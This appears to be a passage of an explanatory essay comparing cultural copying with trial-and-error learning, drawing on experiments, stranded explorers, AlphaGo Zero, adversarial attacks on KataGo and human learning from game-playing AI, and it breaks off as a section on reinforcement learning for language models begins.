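Experiments in Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden found that people copy less than they should to earn as much as possible. Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, asked whether this was true only of Western participants. They had 292 students in Britain, Hong Kong and mainland China design a virtual arrowhead over three seasons of 30 hunts each. Before a hunt, a student could adjust the arrowhead's height, width, thickness, shape and colour, or copy the design of one of five earlier participants,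 whose scores were visible. Students with higher scores received more money.

In the second season, students who copied more scored higher in all four groups. Even so, most hunts involved no copying. The researchers' statistical model for the first season implies that British men copied on about 14 per cent of hunts and British women on about 19 per cent, compared with 26 and 33 per cent for men and women in mainland China. Students in Hong Kong and Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain copied about as rarely as the British. Mesoudi and colleagues concluded that people's readiness to copy varies with culture and is not genetically fixed.

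Because the students chose how much to copy, those who copied more may have differed in other ways. Copying was also unusually safe in this experiment because the five earlier participants had learned only by themselves, so fresh designs were always available however many students copied them. An amount of copying that would help one student could be too much for a whole population. In the first season, copying did not raise scores in Hong Kong or among the recent immigrants, whose best models had done no better than the average student learning alone.

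In the third season, the best design changed three times without warning. The researchers expected less copying because old designs were now riskier to copy, but the students from mainland China copied as much as before and the other three groups copied more. They may have copied because they were uncertain. Morgan and colleagues' participants also followed an outdated majority just after a change, so people do not always copy too little.

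### Does human text meet the conditions?

Copying won the tournament under three conditions: agents performed the best behaviour they knew, each behaviour worked equally well for everyone, and copiers could observe others again when circumstances changed. Human text only partly meets the first two conditions, and pretraining mostly doesn't meet the third.

Authors select some of their writing carefully. A mathematician publishes the proof that worked and leaves out the failed attempts, and a programmer usually shares the version of the code that runs. But people also write to ask questions they can't answer, to joke or to deceive. Text may also work well for its writer and badly for its reader. For example, a company's most profitable advertisement may be a poor guide to what to buy. No agent in the tournament could be misled in this way, because what was best for the performer was also best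 for the copier.

Most written advice comes with no record of whether it worked, though a chess magazine may print a game with its result. The tournament suggests that the missing record matters less than one might think, as long as the writers have made a good selection. People can also benefit from copying when others' rewards are hidden. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (2022) proposes that people explore for themselves but copy those whose behaviour suggests they are succeeding. A reader might similarly trust a repair manual whose author evidently knows the machine.

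Copying may work much better than trial and error for knowledge that hardly anyone could discover on purpose. According to the model in *How does stochasticity in learning impact the accumulation of knowledge*, this applies to knowledge whose production depends heavily on chance, such as food preparation methods that trigger complex chemical reactions.

How quickly text goes out of date depends on the subject, since software instructions may be wrong within a year while a proof from 1900 is still valid. In most models of social learning, copying becomes less useful as the environment changes faster, though *Social learning and memory* points out that this depends on assumptions about the set of behaviours each individual holds. In the first stage of the tournament, each behaviour's payoff had a 1 per cent chance of changing in each round, so about 40 per cent of payoffs would change at least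 once in 50 rounds. *Discountmachine* could cope with this because its agents tracked how old their information was and could copy again at any time. Pretraining text ends at a certain date and mixes old advice with new, often with nothing to show which is which. A language model can get fresher information only if its developers train it further or give it a way to look things up.

Innovate's defeat is weak evidence against RL, because Innovate picked an unknown behaviour at random, whereas an inherited prior guides a pretrained model's attempts. *Discountmachine* also relied on experience. Its agents copied nearly all their behaviours, but they learned each one's current reward by performing it, and dropped those that had stopped working. In this respect they were more like a language model that reads and then practises than one that only reads. They couldn't improve a behaviour after copying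 it, but a model can do so through RL. The second tournament suggests that RL is most useful where the inherited behaviour is still far from the best possible.

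## What happens to learners without inherited know-how?

In the copying tournament, an agent that tried something new always learned a behaviour with at least a small payoff. The real world is often harsher. Someone lost in a desert can try many plants without finding food, and one bad guess may kill them. Several European expeditions ended up in this position in places where local people lived well, because the explorers' upbringing had not taught them how to live there. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) treats these disasters as a natural experiment on what intelligence can do without the right culture. The explorers usually died or suffered terribly, and those who survived often did so thanks to the hospitality of local people.

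### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke led an expedition to cross Australia from south to north. He and a small party made the crossing but ran out of food on the way back. By June 1861 Burke, William Wills and John King were stuck at Cooper Creek, a string of water holes in the desert. Their camels were dead, and they could not carry enough water to reach the nearest colonial outpost. In *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Henrich (2016) notes that they also could not hunt effectively or make traps, spears or fishing hooks, skills that any local adolescent had.

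The Yandruwandha people who lived along the creek gave the men fish and cakes made from nardoo, a small fern that grows on mudflats after rain. Its hard spore cases keep for a long time on dry mud, so they are a staple in droughts. They also contain thiaminase, an enzyme that stops the body from absorbing vitamin B1. A lack of B1 causes beriberi, a wasting disease. Henrich writes that local cooks ground the spore cases, leached the meal with water and baked it in ash. The explorers watched and made their own cakes, but according to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, they did not realise that the nardoo needed soaking.

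When the Yandruwandha moved on, nardoo became the three men's main food. Wills wrote in his diary that starving on it was "by no means unpleasant" because it satisfied his appetite completely, although he could hardly move. He and Burke died of malnutrition hastened by beriberi, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. King found the Yandruwandha again, and they took him in and fed him until rescuers came.

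Trial and error could hardly have corrected this mistake. The cakes filled the men's stomachs and so seemed to be working, while the harm built up slowly and felt much like ordinary hunger. To find the missing step, the men would have had to prepare nardoo in several ways and compare their health weeks later. The critical learners in the earlier models escape Rogers' paradox because they notice when a copied behaviour fails, but Wills had no way to tell that his was failing.

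The missing step may not be the whole explanation. The anthropologist Philip Clarke, in a chapter reprinted in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), quotes an 1894 description of people in Queensland who pounded the spore cases, kneaded the flour with water and baked it, with no separate soaking. The Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* says that local preparation only partly neutralised the enzyme, and that the Yandruwandha got the vitamins they needed from a varied diet. If so, the explorers needed to know how to get a varied diet as well as how to prepare nardoo.

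Two other members of the expedition, Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson, lived for weeks on small amounts of nardoo and survived. They had got lost while carrying messages to Burke. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them with local people and went for help. When the rescuers arrived, one man was searching the ground for nardoo and the other was baking it. A person could evidently survive a few weeks on nardoo, at least with local people nearby.

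Burke had no such guide. The men who led him through part of the country left him at Bulloo, before he reached Cooper Creek, and once there he rudely refused gifts of food from the Yandruwandha. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* attributes what happened to the party to poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune. These causes explain why the men were stranded and learned so little from their neighbours, but not why three adults beside water holes rich in fish could not feed themselves. The Yandruwandha caught those fish at night with finely woven plant-fibre nets staked across the water.

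### Franklin's crews and the Rosses

Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain in May 1845 to look for a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. He had two ships, nearly 130 men and food for three years. In September 1846 ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and they never got free. Franklin died the following June. In April 1848 the 105 remaining men abandoned the ships and set out for a river over 200 miles away, but none of them survived.

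*Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020) reconstructs what Franklin's crews tried. A party that camped on the island in 1847 shot some game. When the crews finally left, they took almost all their remaining food but abandoned at least two shotguns and large piles of woollen clothing. They pulled heavy sledges themselves instead of using dogs, and they do not seem to have built snow huts. Inuit witnesses later described a group of about 40 men who explained by sign language that they were going south to find food. According to Carleton College's *Searches & Final Moments*, these men bought some seal meat and moved on.

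The winter seal hunt shows how much the crews would have had to discover. As Boyd and colleagues describe, an Inuit hunter looked for a breathing hole where snow covered the ice, because the snow kept the seal from hearing his footsteps. He opened the hole, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. Then he covered most of it with snow again, tied a bit of down over the remaining opening and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He struck with a harpoon that had a detachable head tied to a line. A beginner who got everything right except the snow cover would catch no more than one who got everything wrong.

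John Ross and his nephew James had spent four winters in the same part of the Arctic between 1829 and 1833, and lost only three of their party of 23. About a hundred Inuit settled near their ship, and James spoke the language. The Rosses bought fur clothing and, in one summer, 2,800 salmon. They also learned to trap animals, which fed them after they lost contact with the Inuit. But they never mastered igloo-building, and James drove eight dogs so hard on one journey that only two survived, because he did not know they needed a rest day after four days of travel. Roald Amundsen, who wintered on King William Island from 1903, learned to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs from the Netsilik Inuit. He and his crew completed the first voyage through the passage that Franklin had been looking for.

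The comparison has several weaknesses as an experiment. The Rosses led far fewer men, could draw on stores from an earlier shipwreck, and met a whaling ship just in time. The land could support an Inuit settlement of about a hundred people at most, so 105 sailors might have starved there even if they had known how to hunt. Scurvy had weakened them, and lead from their tinned food may have done so too. Boyd and colleagues describe the island as rich in game, but according to Bayne, the crews walked along its barren west and south coasts.

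Boyd and colleagues also say that the crews had two years to use their intelligence. For most of that time, however, the ships supplied food, shelter and warmth, and the Admiralty had not expected anyone to go far from them. The men had little reason to experiment until they were already ill. Franklin's fate is therefore weaker evidence than Boyd and colleagues claim of what clever people can discover in two years. The Rosses and Amundsen are better evidence, because they were naturally no more intelligent than Franklin's officers and did much better by copying the Inuit.

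### A population that lost its tools

Unlike explorers, who are newcomers and usually have little time, the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, or Inughuit, had lived beside the same sea for centuries. Yet in the 1850s they had no kayaks, no bows and arrows and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Char were plentiful in the streams, but the Inughuit could not catch them efficiently. They could not hunt caribou, and they could hunt seals for only part of the year.

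In about 1862 a small group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in Canada. In 1903 one of them told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to shoot with bows, spear fish, build kayaks and add long entrance tunnels to their snow houses. Boyd and colleagues report that the Inughuit adopted the tools at once and that their population then grew. Their first new kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island, but over the next half century the design returned to the slimmer West Greenland form.

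Boyd and colleagues blame the loss on an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older people who knew how to make the tools, but the tools were probably lost earlier. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, report that the kayaks, bows and leisters were already gone when Europeans met the Inughuit in 1817. LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, also place the loss of kayaks and bows before European contact, which they date to 1818. An earlier loss would rule out the epidemic as the original cause, but it would strengthen the main point, because the Inughuit would have gone without these tools for at least 45 years and perhaps much longer.

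The tools would still have been useful. One reconstruction of the region's climate, which Hastrup and colleagues summarise, suggests that conditions favoured reindeer between about 1810 and 1860, when nobody there had a bow. The newcomers also made kayaks from local materials, so a lack of materials can't fully explain why the Inughuit hadn't made any. The Inughuit were still inventing and improving other things, though. The same man told Rasmussen that his people gave up their own sledges for the Inughuit kind, which were better.

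The most likely explanation is that there were too few people. An explorer counted 140 Inughuit in the 1850s, and another counted about 100 a few years later. In a group that small, a skill may depend on two or three experts, and it disappears if they die before anyone has learned it properly. Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna tested part of this idea by asking 100 people to reproduce a picture in a complicated image-editing program. Each participant could leave up to two pages of advice for the next "generation", and newcomers learned from either one predecessor or five. By the tenth generation, everyone in the group with five teachers was more skilled than anyone in the group with one. Another experiment, also with 100 people, began with experts instead of beginners, and skill declined more slowly when learners had more teachers.

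### How much can one person work out?

The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker give individual reasoning more credit. They argue that humans occupy a "cognitive niche" in which people understand cause and effect well enough to invent tools and traps, and to extract poisons and drugs from plants and animals. People then refine these inventions through feedback within their own lifetimes. In their view, social learning means that a discovery takes less effort per person as more people use it.

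Boyd and colleagues reply with Rogers' paradox, but this reply is weaker than it looks, because people in the cognitive-niche account reason as well as copy, much as critical learners do. The lost explorers and the Inughuit are a bigger problem for that account, because they badly needed particular inventions and did not come up with them.

Some castaways have survived alone. Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor, lived by himself on an island off Chile from 1704 to 1709. But the climate was mild, earlier sailors had left goats there, and Selkirk had gone ashore with a musket and a knife. His survival shows that one person can adapt inherited skills to a new place if conditions there are easy enough, but not that he could have worked out how to live on the Arctic ice.

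Hunters in West Greenland used individual ingenuity to change the kayak design they had inherited. They could not shoot from their kayaks because the boats veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not work. He then fastened a half-submerged board to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him badly and hid their crude rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. These hidden boards kept the kayak straight, and fifty years of small improvements turned them into the modern keel.

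Boyd and colleagues explain why starting from something that nearly works helps so much. Suppose the ideal bow is 100 centimetres long and yours is 110. Changing the length at random by one centimetre gives you an even chance of improving it, but changing it by 30 centimetres makes it worse in either direction. A real bow also varies in thickness, taper and curve, so large random changes are even less likely to help. An apprentice who copies a good bow can improve it through small changes, which someone who has never seen a bow can't do because they have no design to start from.

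### Rewards that almost never come

A reinforcement learner that starts from nothing has a similar problem. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the learner gets a reward only if all 20 are right. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576). Until its first success, every attempt earns zero, so there is nothing to reinforce, and attempt 500,000 is no more likely to succeed than the first. If the learner gets each choice right with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p*<sup>20</sup> attempts on average to succeed once.

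| Chance of getting each choice right | Average attempts needed for one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 |
| 60% | 27,351 |
| 70% | 1,253 |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |

An inherited prior can be valuable without containing the solution. If a task requires 20 correct choices, a program that gets each one right 90 per cent of the time completes the task in only 12 per cent of its attempts, but that is often enough for RL to work. If practice raises its accuracy on each choice to 95 per cent, it will complete the task in 36 per cent of its attempts.

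The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard example of this difficulty. The player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope, get past a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, scored zero on it. Human players have an advantage because they already know what keys and ladders are for. In 2018 a program from OpenAI beat the average human player without seeing anyone play, after its designers added an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. Such a reward can replace some inherited knowledge because it gives the program something to learn from before it scores any points.

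### Two routes to a diamond

Researchers have since used the game Minecraft as a harder test. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better pickaxe, smelt iron in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and find a diamond deep underground. A program that presses keys at random may never get beyond collecting wood.

For Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022), OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft and recorded their key presses and mouse movements. One model learned from these recordings to infer a player's actions from video alone, then labelled a huge collection of Minecraft videos from the internet. A second model learned from the labelled videos to predict what a player would do next, much as a language model predicts the next word. When OpenAI then trained this second model with RL, it sometimes made a diamond pickaxe, while the same RL from a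 random start achieved almost nothing.

DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without training on human play. Danijar Hafner, Timothy Lillicrap (who had earlier helped to win the copying tournament) and colleagues described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and published a version in *Nature* in 2025. The program records what happens as it plays the game, and uses these records to learn a "world model" that predicts the outcome and reward of an action. It then practises on many predicted sequences of about 15 steps each, so a few minutes of real play can support a great deal of training. A value function estimates the reward after a sequence ends. The training also encourages some randomness so that the program keeps trying alternatives. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

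Its designers still supplied a good deal. They rewarded it for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the iron pickaxe and the diamond. They made crafting a single action, so the program did not have to move items around a menu. They also made blocks break faster, because a player normally has to hold a button down for some time, which a program choosing partly at random would seldom do.

The milestones probably mattered a great deal. If the 20-choice task gave a reward after every fifth correct choice, and the program could repeat whatever had already worked, each stretch of five would take 32 attempts on average. The whole task would take about 128 attempts instead of a million. DreamerV3 had to discover how to reach each milestone, but people who knew Minecraft had chosen which results to reward. Burke and Wills had no such guidance when they ate nardoo, and the closest thing they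 had to a milestone reward, a full stomach, misled them.

DreamerV3 could also fail repeatedly, because the game restarted whenever its character died. It learned from tens of millions of steps of play. An explorer stranded in the desert has only one life, so the program's practice resembles the accumulated attempts of many generations more than one explorer's experience. The failures of stranded explorers are therefore poor evidence that a machine can't learn alone in a simulation. They are more relevant to tasks where each attempt is slow or expensive, or where a mistake does lasting damage.

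Hafner and colleagues suggested that future agents might learn about the world from internet videos, and two years later Dreamer 4 took a step in that direction. It is the first program to obtain Minecraft diamonds without playing the game during training, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a regularly updated overview of the field, explains that a world model first learned how Minecraft works from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including key presses and mouse movements. A second program learned to imitate the players, then improved by RL inside the world model, with rewards specific to Minecraft. The overview compares this sequence to the training of language models.

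Dreamer 4 did much better than the version of VPT trained only on recordings, with a hundredth of the data. VPT and DreamerV3 are harder to compare, because VPT used ordinary keyboard and mouse controls and had no help with breaking blocks. Still, DreamerV3's results show that a program can find a diamond without human recordings if its failures do little harm and someone has marked the intermediate stages. Dreamer 4 could learn without playing the real game itself only because it had recordings of people playing.

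## How did game-playing systems surpass human tradition?

A program can learn a two-player board game by playing against a copy of itself, which researchers call *self-play*. A beginner who faces an equally bad opponent wins about half the time, so the program gets informative rewards from the first game, and its opponent improves as it does. It therefore doesn't need milestone rewards like those DreamerV3 had in Minecraft.

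Reinforcement learning's best-known success was in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Rulebooks for the modern game date to 557 CE (Beheim, 2025, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*). In 2017, a program that had never seen a human game became stronger than any human player within three days.

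### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

A Go player has roughly 250 possible moves at each turn, so no computer can check every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo dealt with this partly by learning from people. It learned from 30 million positions in games between human experts before it improved through self-play, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

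Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not train on the human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop built around one neural network. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate *v* of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its internal numbers are random at the start, so neither output is useful yet.

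Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations. At every step of a continuation it picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*T* / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *T* is the number of tries for all moves together, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. It has tried move A, which the network gave a probability of 60 per cent, 80 times with an average evaluation of 0.1. It has tried move B, which the network gave only 10 per cent, five times with an average of 0.3. The formula gives about 0.17 for A and 0.47 for B, so the search tries B next. If B keeps looking good, most of the remaining tries will go to it, and the search will end up recommending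 a move that the network thought unlikely.

The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

for the positions in the game. Here *z* is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, *p* is the network's probability for a move, and *π* is the probability the search gave it, based on how often it tried the move. The first term brings the network's evaluations closer to the actual results, and the second brings its move probabilities closer to those of the search. (A third term, left out here, keeps the network's internal numbers small.) A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. The network therefore learns its moves by imitation, but what it imitates is its own play after 0.4 seconds of search.

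The number of training games for AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee, comes from Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. The other figures in the table come from Silver and colleagues.

| Program | Started from | Training time | Training games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Several months | 30 million | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
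| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Random play | 3 days | 4.9 million | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | – | – | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Random play | 40 days | 29 million | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win was partly due to a better network, not just to leaving out human games. When Silver and colleagues tested the design changes separately, each of the two main ones added around 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, a lead that should win about 97 per cent of games. The match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because Master had the same network design and learning method but started from human games. Master lost clearly, but it also used hand-made descriptions of the board, so the human games may not be why it lost. Still, the match shows that a program could reach the highest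 level without human games.

### Predicting people and beating them

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves, using amateur games from an online Go server. It predicted 54 per cent of the moves in professional games. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted only 49 per cent after three days, but it had overtaken the human-trained player within the first 24 hours. A network trained to predict human moves learns to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their good moves. The amateur games probably gave this network more mistakes to copy, and one trained on professional games might have played better.

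Much of what human players had passed down was evidently sound. AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals on 49 per cent of moves, and it had never seen a professional game, so it had reached those moves independently. A random guess among 250 moves would be right less than 1 per cent of the time.

The same is true of *joseki*, the standard sequences of moves that players learn for the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered at least five common ones, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and after ten hours the corner move it played most was weak. By 19 hours its play showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. At 47 hours the corner sequence it played most was the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals. It later replaced the usual version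 with a previously unknown variation that it rated more highly.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. It had no teacher to explain a ladder in a minute, so it had to work it out from the results of its games.

Human tradition can also favour reputation over results, a weakness that self-play avoids. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move that had a respectable win rate. As Beheim recounts, professionals soon stopped playing it. They may have been right to trust him, but they were relying on his reputation. AlphaGo Zero had no expert opinions to follow and learned which moves to keep from the results of its own games.

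DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a program called AlphaZero. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes only one difference in AlphaZero's self-play: each new network began producing training games immediately, without first having to beat the old one.

### What people still supplied

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that their method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The technical paper is more careful and lists what the program received. The designers gave it the rules, the legal moves in each position and a way of scoring finished games. They matched the network to the grid of the board and built in the fact that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. They also tuned the search settings to make the program play better.

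In 2018, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that it was an overstatement to say AlphaGo Zero had started from a blank slate. He pointed mainly to its tree search, which was built in rather than learned. The objection is strong because computer scientists had invented that kind of search to play Go. Although AlphaGo Zero inherited no human games, it inherited the results of years of human work on Go programs.

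Later work weakens the objection somewhat. Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program called QZero from random play, without any search during training, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*. After five months on seven graphics processors, it reached a level they describe as comparable to AlphaGo's. Search during training was not essential for learning Go at a high level, though AlphaGo Zero used it to reach a much higher one. Marcus is right that people supplied a method for learning, but these programs learned good play without the human games that earlier programs relied on.

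The designers also supplied a perfect simulator. Because the rules determine exactly what position follows from each move, the program could explore 1,600 continuations before every move and play millions of games. Such a simulator is harder to replace outside games, since a doctor, for example, can't try 1,600 treatments on a patient before choosing one.

The other was an unambiguous score. People usually stop a game of Go when both players can see who owns what, and they agree on which stones are as good as captured. The official human rules do not give a clear score if a game stops before the borders are settled. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position. In formal mathematics, a proof checker provides a similarly clear test, and DeepMind used one for a later system, AlphaProof. But an unambiguous score isn't always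 enough for a system trained by self-play to play well with people, because success in some cooperative games depends on conventions that partners already share.

### Is play against oneself asocial?

AlphaGo Zero learned only by its own trial and error, which makes its learning asocial by definition. But its training resembled a culture in one respect, because each network learned from games played by its most successful predecessors, much as an apprentice may learn from the best hunter of the previous generation. At regular intervals, a new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. The best network then played 25,000 games against itself, and new networks learned from the latest 500,000 of these self-play games.

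Still, self-play is closer to individual learning, because everything in those records came from trying moves and seeing who won. It also avoids the problem in Rogers' model, in which copiers pass on behaviour that no one has checked. Every game of Go tests the moves again, and the rules never change, so good moves do not go out of date.

Self-play lacks the variety of human opponents, who had different teachers and have different habits. A copy has the same habits and gaps as the original. If neither side ever tries a certain attack, neither learns to defend against it.

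### How to beat a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such gaps in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. The researchers trained a second program, the "adversary", only to beat KataGo. It could make only legal moves, but it could consult KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond. The adversary started with random play and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers matched it with early versions of KataGo first and with stronger ones as it improved.

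The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered across the area KataGo controlled. Human players would treat those stones as captured, but under Tromp–Taylor rules they prevented KataGo from counting the territory around them. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

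The researchers trained another adversary against the protected version of KataGo, and it found a deeper weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before it lost the stones.

| KataGo's search before each move | Games | Won by the adversary |
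|---|---|---|
| 4,096 positions | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that even the lowest of these search settings made KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it is not a practical fix, because the highest setting takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs, but people can use its method. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without any help from a computer. He won even when he gave the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. People had used KataGo as a sparring partner since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

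In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real self-play covers only a tiny fraction of possible games, and KataGo's games against itself probably contained very few large rings under attack. The defence that KataGo's developers tried supports this explanation. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo, using little search, won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. But after further training against the improved versions, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games, still by capturing rings. When KataGo searched 100,000 positions per move, the adversary won 17.5 per cent of 40 games.

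Wang and colleagues showed that a system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a human player would avoid. They did not test whether training on human games would have protected KataGo. Self-play replaced human tradition as a source of good moves, but a program could not learn from it about dangers that never came up in its own games.

### What human players learned from the machines

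In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a person would play it at one in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. This version had started from human games, and reinforcement learning still took it beyond them.

Go players then had a new source to copy. The quality of professional moves had been fairly stable before the new programs arrived. *Computers and chess masters* reports that move quality began to rise after a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017, and was two percentage points higher in less than two years. Young players improved most. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while others did, so the programs probably caused the improvement. However, military service may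 also have left the soldiers less time to practise.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found that human players also became more inventive. Beheim summarises their result as a marked increase in new opening moves between 2018 and 2021, together with better play. Once the programs were available, novel moves also tended to be good. This suggests that players did more than change their style, but it does not show how much they understood and how much they had memorised.

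Beheim's own analysis makes the change look smaller. He examined 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas in the early 1930s young professionals had tried many radically new ones. The two findings are compatible because a player can open in a familiar way and still choose better moves later. Human players had also been moving towards the machines' style for a long time. When researchers replayed 300 years of games, the moves chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero matched the human moves increasingly often over time, with a steep rise after 2017.

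Schut and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people can learn what a machine has discovered. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses but people do not yet have. They checked whether one AI system could teach a concept to another, as a sign that people might be able to learn it too. Grandmasters who saw a few examples of AlphaZero's play were able to apply selected concepts. This shows that experts can learn such ideas, but not that the ideas will last among ordinary players.

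In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) used an online game with 1,155 people to study the survival of such strategies. Each player made ten moves along the links of a network, and each link was worth between −50 and +400 points. Taking the best reward available at every move earned at most 2,000 points. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach the links worth 400 and earn up to 2,650.

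The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three first-generation players were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The programs had practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while first-generation human players had time for six networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines, but not which ones.

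Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person's line. In all 15 populations with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. Nine of these populations still had it in the last generation, three generations after anyone could last watch a machine, and six lost it. Every player in the last generation of the populations with machines had a chain of teachers that led back to a machine. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in each generation after the first also described the strategy in writing.

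People in the mixed populations outscored the others by about 405 points per network in the first generation that learned from machines, but by only about 229 in the last. This lead shrank partly because some populations lost the strategy. With only eight players in a generation, a skill can disappear by chance, as skills probably did among the Inughuit.

Brinkmann and colleagues had adjusted the task's difficulty in pilot experiments until people rarely found the strategy but could easily learn it. Visible scores made it easy to see who was worth copying, and 87 per cent of participants chose the highest scorer on offer. When the researchers varied these conditions in a computer simulation, strategies that were hard to pass on did not spread or last, and the problem was worse when learners could not tell who was doing well. The researchers give AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting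 protein shapes, as a real case of a discovery that people have not been able to absorb. Biologists use its predictions but have not learned to make them themselves.

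## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond human text?

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves, but a language model that started from random words would almost never write a correct proof, so developers begin RL with a pretrained model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this inherited prior both helps and limits RL. It makes right answers common enough for RL to find, but it also shapes what the model tries, and attempts that stray far from it are usually nonsense. RL might then discover very little and mainly make the model more reliable at what it could already do.

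### Learning from a group of answers

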